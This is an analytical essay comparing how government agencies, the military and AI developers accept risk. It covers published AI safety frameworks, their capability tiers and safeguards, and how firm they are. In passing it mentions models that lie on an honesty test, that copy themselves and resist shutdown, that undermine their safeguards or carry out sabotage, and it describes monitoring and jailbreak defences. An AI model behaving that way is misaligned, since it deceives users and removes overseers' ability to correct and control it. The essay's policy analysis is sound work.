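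The inspector general lowered the programme's rating from level 4 to level 2 on a five-level scale. At level 2, an agency has documented its policies but does not consistently implement them. At level 3 it implements them consistently, and at level 4 it also measures whether they work. The US government's budget office regards only level 4 and above as effective security, so written policies alone are not enough. In a June follow-up, the Federal Reserve OIG's *Terminations of the 2025 Security Control Reviews for Three CFPB Systems* (2026), the inspector general named the lack of authorisation as a problem for one of the three systems whose controls it had set out to test.

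None of these audits links an accepted risk to a break-in, and some of the undocumented decisions may have been sensible. The CFPB also kept up some substantive work, including weekly meetings with the people responsible for its systems. But the auditors found that two large organisations failed to keep up the written reasons and review dates for the risks they accepted, and that the IRS did so again after promising to improve.

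### A more senior signature for a larger risk

The US military has a stricter procedure for accepting safety risks. MIL-STD-882E, which the armed services use when developing weapons and other systems, sorts hazards into four levels by the severity and probability of an accident. The standard, published in the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), does not specify which officials can accept these risks. A separate instruction, the department's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), names them.

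| Risk level | An example from the standard's matrix | Who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| High | A death that is likely at some time in an item's life | The acquisition executive of the service or of the whole department |
| Serious | A death that is unlikely but possible | An official at the level of program executive officer |
| Medium | A death so improbable that it may never happen | The program manager |
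| Low | An occasional injury that costs no working days | The program manager |

A named official must accept even the lowest level of risk before anyone can expose people, equipment or the environment to the hazard. A hazard that could kill someone never ranks low unless engineers have eliminated it, and training, warnings and protective equipment do not count as elimination. This avoids a fault of risk matrices described earlier, in which a severe risk ranks low merely because it is improbable.

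The standard also puts acceptance near the end of the process. A programme should first try to design the hazard out. If it can't, it should reduce the risk through design changes, then protective devices, then warning devices, and only then through signs, procedures and training. It must verify that the chosen measures are in place and validate that they work. The programme's register lists the initial risk, the target risk and the risk during a particular event separately, so staff have less opportunity to record a planned reduction as an achieved one. If later accidents or user reports show that a risk is higher than people thought, an official has to accept it again.

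Requiring a senior official to accept the risk probably would not have been enough to ground the Shuttle, since Weeks was already a senior official at headquarters. The requirement for users to agree might have mattered more. For serious and high risks, a representative of the users, equal in standing to the official who accepts the risk, must formally concur. John Young, the head of NASA's astronaut office, told the Rogers Commission that the joint was "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Under this requirement, someone representing the astronauts would at least have had to hear about it.

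The procedure's weakness is that it sets no upper limit on acceptable risk. The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Because the standard is itself a published policy, readers also can't tell from its text how faithfully individual programmes follow it.

### SolarWinds' public security statement

The software company SolarWinds published a Security Statement on its website describing how it protected its systems. Foreign government hackers later compromised its Orion software and used it to get into many companies and government agencies. The attack, known as Sunburst, came to light in 2020. In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. According to The Hacker News' *SEC Drops SolarWinds Case After Years* (2025),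 the SEC accused them of defrauding investors by overstating the company's security practices and understating or failing to disclose known risks.

In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the case. According to *SEC Dismisses Cyber Disclosure Case Against SolarWinds and CISO*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, the judge ruled that the company's other public statements before the attack were puffery, too vague and promotional to support a fraud claim. The judge also ruled that the company's first official notices about the attack, in December 2020, were not misleading, and that the legal requirement for internal accounting controls, which the SEC had relied on, did not extend to cybersecurity.

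The judge allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to proceed, finding that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown acted with the state of mind fraud requires. The ruling came before any trial of the evidence, so it did not establish that the statement was false. But it showed that a company's specific public claims about its safeguards can expose it to a fraud suit when vaguer assurances do not.

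SolarWinds maintained that it had done what its Security Statement said, and the SEC eventually agreed with much of this. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025), the SEC acknowledged in a joint statement of undisputed facts that the company had implemented practices from the Security Statement, including controlling access by role, enforcing password complexity and testing software for weaknesses during development. The SEC would also have had trouble proving that anyone meant to deceive investors. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* points out that Brown had not drafted the Security Statement and that the company had published it for customers nearly a year before it first sold shares to the public.

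SolarWinds asked the court in April 2025 to decide the remaining claim in its favour without a trial. In July, before the judge had ruled, the two sides announced a settlement in principle, but they never completed it. On 20 November they agreed instead to end the case permanently. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), says that the agency acted "in the exercise of its discretion" and that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Neither side admitted wrongdoing or recovered its costs, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC and SolarWinds Litigation Dismissed Following Joint Stipulation*.

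After two years of litigation by a regulator with legal powers to demand evidence, the public still has no finding on how completely SolarWinds's safeguards ran. No court compared the company's whole statement with its practice, and even the agreed facts mainly concern whether certain practices existed, not their coverage or effectiveness. The outcome therefore doesn't fully vindicate SolarWinds, but it also doesn't support people who cite the company as an example of empty published assurances.

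### How far these records carry

Investigators write long reports about disasters but rarely about accepted risks that caused no harm. Readers can easily find decisions to accept the risk in a collection of disasters, but they can't tell from it how often such decisions end badly. The night before the Challenger launch, NASA's managers made a similar mistake by looking only at the temperatures of flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage. They saw nothing unusual, because damage had occurred at both warm and cool temperatures. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights and found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

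In the almost three years between the waiver's approval and the *Challenger* launch, the Shuttle flew 19 times and returned safely each time, which made the waiver look like a success. If each flight had carried a 5% chance of disaster, the chance of 19 safe returns in a row would still have been about 38%. A run like that is weak evidence that a risk is small, and it was even weaker evidence about a launch much colder than any of the 19.

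A single failure can still disprove a general rule, and the Shuttle record shows that neither a high risk rank nor an acceptance signed by a senior official guarantees a control. Hindsight bias is less of a problem in the audits, because the auditors examined risks whether or not harm had followed. However, TIGTA chose its samples by judgement and warned against projecting from them. The audits show how easily reviews lapse, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens in other organisations, let alone at AI developers.

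AI developers have some advantages over these industries. One Thiokol engineer thought that some of the long-term repairs to the joint would take several years, while a developer that has already built a blocking classifier can switch it on far more quickly. The developer therefore has less excuse for operating for years under a waiver. But NASA recovered nearly all of its boosters from the sea and could measure the damage to each ring. AI developers often lack such evidence, because a person who gets dangerous help from a model may leave nothing that the developer recognises as a failure. Developers also face attackers who look for the weakest point in their safeguards, a problem NASA didn't have with the rings.

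The largest difference for a member of the public is access to evidence. The Rogers Commission had internal memos, test results and testimony from the people who made the decisions, and federal inspectors general must evaluate their agencies' information security every year. Someone who has only an AI developer's published tier is closer to an outsider in 1981 who knew only that the Shuttle's booster joint was ranked 1R. That outsider would naturally have concluded that the joint had a working backup.

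## What safeguards the developers' published tiers call for

AI developers' safety frameworks describe the measures that go with their risk tiers, whereas a member of the public who knew the booster joint's rank would not have known what NASA had to do about it. Most of these measures apply only once a model could contribute to a catastrophe. Some are specific, such as running a blocking classifier, while others only describe the result a safeguard should achieve.

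### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which the company defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas. A High model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and a Critical model opens a route that has no precedent.

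| Area | High: the model can… | What High requires | Critical: the model can… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before outside release | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | The same, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
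| AI self-improvement | help each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Security controls | fully automate AI research |

Security controls protect the model from theft and tampering. A misaligned model acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it.

One model can have different ranks in different areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but reports that none reached High in self-improvement. The safeguards called for depend on the area as well as the rank, and High in self-improvement calls only for security controls. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released at High in self-improvement. Astra still needed much more than security controls because it was also Critical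 in cybersecurity.

This is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it appears not to have published a new version by early December. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows that it was still testing models against the High and Critical thresholds in November.

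A High model must have adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three areas, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying them would satisfy that instruction, but the framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a promised safeguard is not enough.

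Version 2 does not contain the Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but in September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated a model Critical for the first time. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published a month earlier, set out the controls for that model's development, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring wherever the model worked as an agent. The framework does not list these measures as the requirements for Critical.

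OpenAI is still working out what evidence it should have before it continues training a model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It said it was building towards full safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence that a system is safe enough.

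### How OpenAI chooses safeguards and accepts risk

For a High model, OpenAI's staff list the plausible ways the proposed release could lead to severe harm. They match each one to safeguards, then choose how to measure how well each safeguard works and what score it has to reach. The procedure is sensible, but it doesn't specify which safeguards to use.

OpenAI can argue that malicious users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. It needs at least one of these arguments for every plausible route to harm. An appendix gives examples of supporting safeguards, including training the model to refuse, blocking unsafe requests automatically and checking users' identities. OpenAI warns that the list is illustrative and does not define which safeguards it will apply to a given launch. The public can therefore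 infer from a High rating in biology that OpenAI must have a sufficient safeguard against misuse, but not that it must use a blocking classifier.

The text on security is firmer. OpenAI states that it will require security practices for High models, including multi-factor authentication, strict access limits, staff on call around the clock and regular outside audits.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, receives two internal reports. A Capabilities Report gives the test results. If a model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report lists the safeguards against each route to harm, details how well they work, and assesses the remaining risk. OpenAI describes this report as covering "planned" safeguards, but it instructs the group to judge the safeguards "in place" and their effectiveness. The difference matters because it is easy to record a planned reduction in risk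 as one already achieved.

The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The company's leadership appoints the group's members and can also decide without the group.

This makes someone with real authority responsible for accepting the risk, which is one of the conditions that separate acceptance from neglect. OpenAI may ask outside experts for advice, but nobody outside the company has to agree. The US military's procedure is stricter on this point because it requires users to agree.

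### What applies below High

OpenAI's framework once had low and medium levels as well. The company removed them in version 2, explaining that they played no part in carrying out its work. A model below High now has no named tier.

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests before release, with warning scores set in advance. If the model stays under those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for deeper research, such as trials with human experts. A smaller or modified version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly.

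A model that requires "no further action" can still have safeguards. OpenAI has usage policies and other protections against less severe harms, and it trains its models to refuse requests for help with building weapons. But the framework does not require any particular safeguard for releasing a model below High. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying the model, but it promises information about the safeguards it has implemented only for models beyond High.

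The tests are designed to be cautious. Evaluators use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what users might achieve. This reduces but can't eliminate the risk, described earlier, that a test will miss an ability and put a model in too low a tier.

OpenAI sets High thresholds only for dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It keeps several dangers that don't yet meet all five conditions in a separate group for research, including nuclear and radiological weapons, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and its ability to undermine its own safeguards. It handles political persuasion under other policies. A danger may lack a threshold because evaluators can't yet measure it,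 so the lack of one is not evidence that the danger is small.

### Risk tiers without their own safeguards

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework uses risk tiers numbered 1 to 3 for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control over a model. It has no numbered tiers for a fourth risk, harmful manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to that risk exploratory. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

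In biology and cybersecurity, the definitions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow those of High and Critical. Tier 1, the lowest, is more informative because it describes models that have no name in the older framework but could still do some harm. A Tier 1 model may lower barriers for experts in biology and give them step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. In cybersecurity, it may give material technical help to an attack that is already under way and uses known methods.

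OpenAI does not attach a set of safeguards to any of these tiers. It promises to tailor its measures to the model and how it is released, then make what it calls a risk acceptance determination. Its staff consider how large and how probable the harm is, the model's tier, and the safeguards already implemented, and they add a safety margin. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without further measures. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI records why and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reason.

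That record supplies the written reason that a real acceptance needs. OpenAI also gives an example of a safety margin it has used, treating models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. But the determination includes no figure for acceptable risk, so an outsider could not use it to show that a particular release broke the limit.

OpenAI's newer document also covers a wider range of disasters than the *Preparedness Framework*. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* is thousands of deaths. But the biological ability that puts a model in Tier 2 is the same one that makes it High, so OpenAI has not lowered the level of ability at which a model moves up a tier.

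### Anthropic's change from safety levels to plans and reports

Anthropic's earlier policy connected tiers to safeguards more directly. Its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) were numbered sets of protections. If a model reached certain capability thresholds, Anthropic had to upgrade to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which protected against theft of the model, or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which protected against misuse. Models below those thresholds stayed under the existing ASL-2 protections.

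A standard could still be published before its safeguards were ready. Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy's web page the October 2024 plans for ASL-3, its standard for more dangerous models, which it published while its teams were still building the deployment safeguards. The teams planned four layers: access controls, classifiers that would check prompts and answers in real time, slower and more detailed monitoring, and a procedure for responding quickly to jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic called these descriptions non-binding.

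Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this structure in February 2026. The policy, now at version 3.4, lists two sets of measures beside each threshold. The first is Anthropic's own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone because, if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

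Anthropic's plan is most specific for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include blocking classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, access controls for trusted users who have exemptions, continual testing for jailbreaks, and security controls. Anthropic reserves the right to change the details, but promises that any replacement will be at least as robust.

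For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop *new* weapons of this kind, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The industry-wide recommendation is that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded groups are unlikely to defeat the safeguards reliably or steal the model. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4, which is meant to hold against very capable state attackers, but its own plan for these models does not include that level of security.

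Another threshold covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that later has catastrophic consequences. For these systems, Anthropic promises only to report on their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. It expects to be able to argue that such sabotage will not happen. In this part of the plan, it does not commit to any particular monitor or minimum monitoring coverage.

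Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. The plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development work, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, and externally reviewed risk reports. OpenAI's Critical threshold sets a higher bar for pace, at about five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. A company whose progress doubled could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting that part of OpenAI's. It would probably have passed OpenAI's High threshold much earlier, since a good enough engineering assistant meets it.

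Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments. For each finished goal, it gives a target date and a status. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. Such entries at least separate the company's plans from what it reports having done.

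Anthropic's risk reports describe the safeguards that are actually operating. The company says the reports cover all its deployed models, so even a model below every threshold, for which the thresholds call for no special safeguards, gets some assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on monitoring of internal use, sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach), blocking classifiers and important limitations. The reports also explain why Anthropic believes the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review of a report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

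### Google DeepMind, Meta and the four compared

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches one of these levels for misuse, the company must develop safeguards and make a safety case before general release. An internal governance body then decides whether the case is adequate. The framework recommends a security level for each threshold but leaves the choice of deployment safeguards largely to the safety case. Google DeepMind also tracks some lower capability levels, but it requires a safety case only for the critical ones.

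Meta's February 2025 framework was even more general. It ranked models by how much they would help someone carry out a specific catastrophic scenario. At the critical level, Meta would stop development, and at the high level, it would withhold the model until safeguards reduced the risk to moderate. Meta could release a moderate model with measures that depended on the test results and the type of release, which could mean strong safeguards or very few.

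| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer ranks | Capability in three areas | Capability, and in some cases how people use the system | Capability before safeguards | Help towards a specific catastrophic scenario |
| What applies at the bottom | Tests, then possibly no further action | No special safeguards, but inclusion in risk reports | Tracking of some lower levels | Measures that depend on the tests and the release |
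| Are safeguards named? | Security practices are; misuse safeguards are only illustrated | Yes for weapons; for sabotage the plan is to report | Mostly not; the safety case must be adequate | Mostly not; the risk must fall to moderate |
| Evidence before release | Capabilities Report and, from High upwards, a Safeguards Report | Risk reports, with updates on individual models between them | A safety case for each critical level reached | An assessment of the risk left after safeguards |
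| Who accepts the residual risk | The chief executive or a designee | Anthropic, by weighing risks against benefits | A governance body in the company | Senior managers |

In all four cases the developer itself accepts the residual risk, although most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The frameworks differ more in how easily an outsider could tell if a developer had fallen short. If Anthropic released a model that could help novices make biological weapons and ran no classifier on it, it would clearly depart from its published plan. The same omission would not necessarily breach OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI could argue that another safeguard was sufficient.

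### One model under two frameworks

Suppose a developer has trained a model that finds mistakes in professional biologists' experiments and gives them detailed procedures. It would save an expert some time in producing a known biological weapon, but in trials, people with only a basic science background get no closer to making one with it than with ordinary tools.

Under OpenAI's framework, this model is not High in biology, because that threshold concerns novices. It is not Critical, because the weapon is not new and the model cannot do all the work alone. It fits the description of Tier 1. If it is also below High in the other two areas, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend taking no further action, and OpenAI could release it to the public without special safeguards.

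The result is much the same under Anthropic's policy. One of its weapons thresholds concerns people with basic training, and the other concerns new weapons that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The model reaches neither, so the policy does not call for ASL-3 protections. Anthropic would still have to account for the model in its risk reports.

Both companies could therefore release a model that gives some help to a malicious expert. That may be reasonable if such people are rare and gain little from the model, but testing the model's abilities can't show how rare they are. To meet the conditions for adequate acceptance set out earlier, the developer would have to ask what such a person could achieve.

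Suppose a later version can help a novice make a known chemical weapon that might kill dozens of people, but not thousands. OpenAI's High threshold, read literally, covers known chemical threats, so this version would need safeguards before release. OpenAI could argue that light safeguards are enough, because their purpose is to reduce the risk of severe harm, which starts at thousands of victims. Anthropic's threshold requires a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. If this version doesn't reach that threshold, Anthropic could release it without special safeguards, although it could still choose to add them.

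If a third version can help the same novice make and use a weapon that could kill thousands, it crosses the threshold in both frameworks. Anthropic's plan then calls for blocking classifiers, access controls and continual testing for jailbreaks. OpenAI must have safeguards it judges sufficient and publish some information about them, though it may summarise or redact the details.

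## How firm the published commitments are

A framework that calls for a blocking classifier protects people only if the company that wrote it follows it, and the company can also change it. Supporters of published tiers accept this but argue that the promises are still useful.

### The case for if-then promises

Many frameworks contain promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place, or we will wait". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's first policy and later led the work on version 3, was an early advocate of these if-then commitments. A company can make such a promise before it has a dangerous model, when keeping it still requires little sacrifice. Karnofsky expected people who disagreed about the dangers of AI to agree on conditions for a pause more readily than on an immediate pause, and he hoped this agreement would lead to regulation.

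A promise with a threshold also gives engineers a target. Anthropic published its ASL-3 plans before all the safeguards were ready, and it had the protections in place before it replaced the policy in February 2026. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, that Karnofsky has stressed how much effort this took. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have built the same safeguards without the policy, but a written requirement makes it harder to put the work off.

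Publication also lets outsiders object when a company changes its commitments or breaks them. They can compare one version of a framework with the next, or compare the text with what the company does.

Companies also copy each other's frameworks. OpenAI notes in its *Preparedness Framework* that its Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted four companies with published frameworks in September 2024, and by December 2025 there were twelve. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on the frameworks when they wrote rules for AI developers.

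This is good evidence that safety documents spread between companies, but weaker evidence that safeguards do. Governments were partly responsible for the spread of documents, since most of the companies had promised them a framework at the Seoul summit. A company can also copy a rival's report format without copying its classifier, and a vague promise gives engineers little guidance on what to build and makes it hard for critics to show that the company has broken it.

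### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at SaferAI, measured how much the twelve frameworks commit their companies to. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. These four groups count equally.

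A framework scores 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% on one it covers moderately well and 100% on one where its coverage is exemplary. "We will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked it for consistency across companies.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. No company reached 50% in any of the four groups. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' published provisions on each criterion would score 54%.

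Nearly all the frameworks shared three weaknesses. Nine of the twelve scored zero on looking for unidentified kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate in terms an outsider could verify, because they used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. They therefore lack a clear limit on the risk being accepted, which is one of the four conditions that separate accepting a risk from neglecting it. The median score for measures against loss of control over a model was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

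The frameworks were also firmer about protecting models from theft than about preventing misuse. A company that combined the best provisions from all twelve would score 74% on theft protection and 40% on misuse prevention. Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is because security teams can borrow established practice, while no equivalent exists for deploying AI safely. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

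The grading is severe partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also read only the frameworks, so a company lost marks if it put the details in another document. This partly explains why Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, although other graders place Google DeepMind higher.

A larger limitation is that the scores are based on what a company publishes, not on tests of its safeguards. The median company could triple its score by copying sentences from its peers, without changing any of its safeguards. A company with excellent safeguards might score badly because it wrote little about them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. They also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document for test results, even though it had committed in its framework to share them.

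The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which was safety frameworks. Anthropic had the best grade both in that area (B-) and overall (C+). The institute found that the leading companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The index groups its framework indicators under the same four headings that Stelling and colleagues used, so the similar rankings are weaker confirmation than if the graders had started from different ideas of a good framework.

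### What companies report about their own progress

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a table showing how far eight companies had implemented the frameworks they promised at Seoul. For both Anthropic and xAI, the table lists most of the policies, processes and technical safeguards as fully implemented and operational. The institute based both entries on the companies' own answers to a survey.

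| Company | Framework score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Implementation in the November 2025 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% (version 2.2) | B- | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | Extent unclear |
| Meta | 21% | C- | Extent unclear |
| xAI | 16% | D | Substantially implemented |
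| Z.ai | Not scored | D- | In progress |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not scored | D- | Had not signed |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | F | Had not signed |

Anthropic and xAI have the same entry in the last column, but their frameworks committed them to very different amounts of work. A company that promises little can do most of what it promised quickly. For risk treatment, which covers safeguards, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 41% and xAI 5%.

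xAI had also made at least one firm promise that it then read narrowly. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, and argues that a model acting on its own makes dishonesty more dangerous.

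The entry for the Chinese company Z.ai has a more basic problem. The table lists its framework as published, but Stelling and colleagues listed the company, under its older name Zhipu AI, among those that had not published one, and the July 2026 index also found no published framework. Anyone can check whether a document is on a website, but a mistake about whether a classifier runs on all of a company's traffic could last much longer because hardly anyone outside the company can check.

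### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's policy once included a public pledge not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless the company had measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February 2026, removed the wording. Anthropic still promised some safeguards regardless of what its rivals did, but Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause if it failed to provide even those.

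The main reason Anthropic gave was that if it paused alone, it would fall behind competitors and lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Its other reason is that the tiers gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed a threshold, since crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a halt. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky wrote of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions because of it. Car engineers have the same incentive when they can halve their work by moving a hazard down one class. Outsiders can rely less on a company to assign a tier correctly when that tier would place heavier demands on the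 company.

The new version also loosened other commitments about future models. Anthropic had previously set out safeguards for two levels of capability beyond its current models, and now did so for only one. It also dropped a promise that, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals fell behind. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

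However, Anthropic did not remove any safeguard it was already running. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safeguards that were clearly more effective, provided the cost was comparable. The change is therefore weak evidence of how well a model that was public that February was protected. It matters more for later models, whose safeguards Anthropic might not finish in time.

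The old promise was also less firm than it looked. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The wider exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct people who thought the commitment was binding.

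Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new risk reports, especially because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they still objected that breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, whereas admitting to an unacceptable risk in a report and justifying the release anyway probably wouldn't. They added that other companies might copy the weaker promises without the reports, and that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

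The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher and wanted Anthropic to restore the commitment. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic explained itself at length, but Stelling and colleagues found less explanation when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks in 2025. xAI replaced a commitment to have outside teams test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, and changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework. Such changes may reflect what a company has learned, or may not affect its internal practice, but a reader can't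 tell from the new text alone.

Anthropic has kept revising its policy, and in May 2026 it changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anyone who relies on a published tier therefore needs to know which version of the policy was in force when the company assigned it.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information supporting its claim that they are.

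OpenAI reasons that a rival's unprotected model raises the risk for everyone and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve, because someone OpenAI's model refuses can use the rival's. That is true, but OpenAI's safeguards are still useful. Suppose a rival's filter stops 40% of dangerous attempts and OpenAI's stops 90%. If the two filters fail independently, a person who tries both models succeeds 64% of the time. If OpenAI then weakens its filter to stop only 50%, it is still more protective than its rival, but the person now succeeds 80% of the time. The weaker filter makes no difference only if the rival's model helps with everything that OpenAI's would help with.

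The exception could also lower standards gradually. After OpenAI moves to 50%, another developer might release a model whose filter stops only 20%, and OpenAI could consider moving to 30%. Each step might add little to a risk that has already grown. The clause does not specify whether OpenAI should compare the overall risk with its level before the first step or just before the latest one. Stelling and colleagues report that researchers have similar worries about several frameworks. Google DeepMind's 2025 revision allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophic scenario possible. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies.

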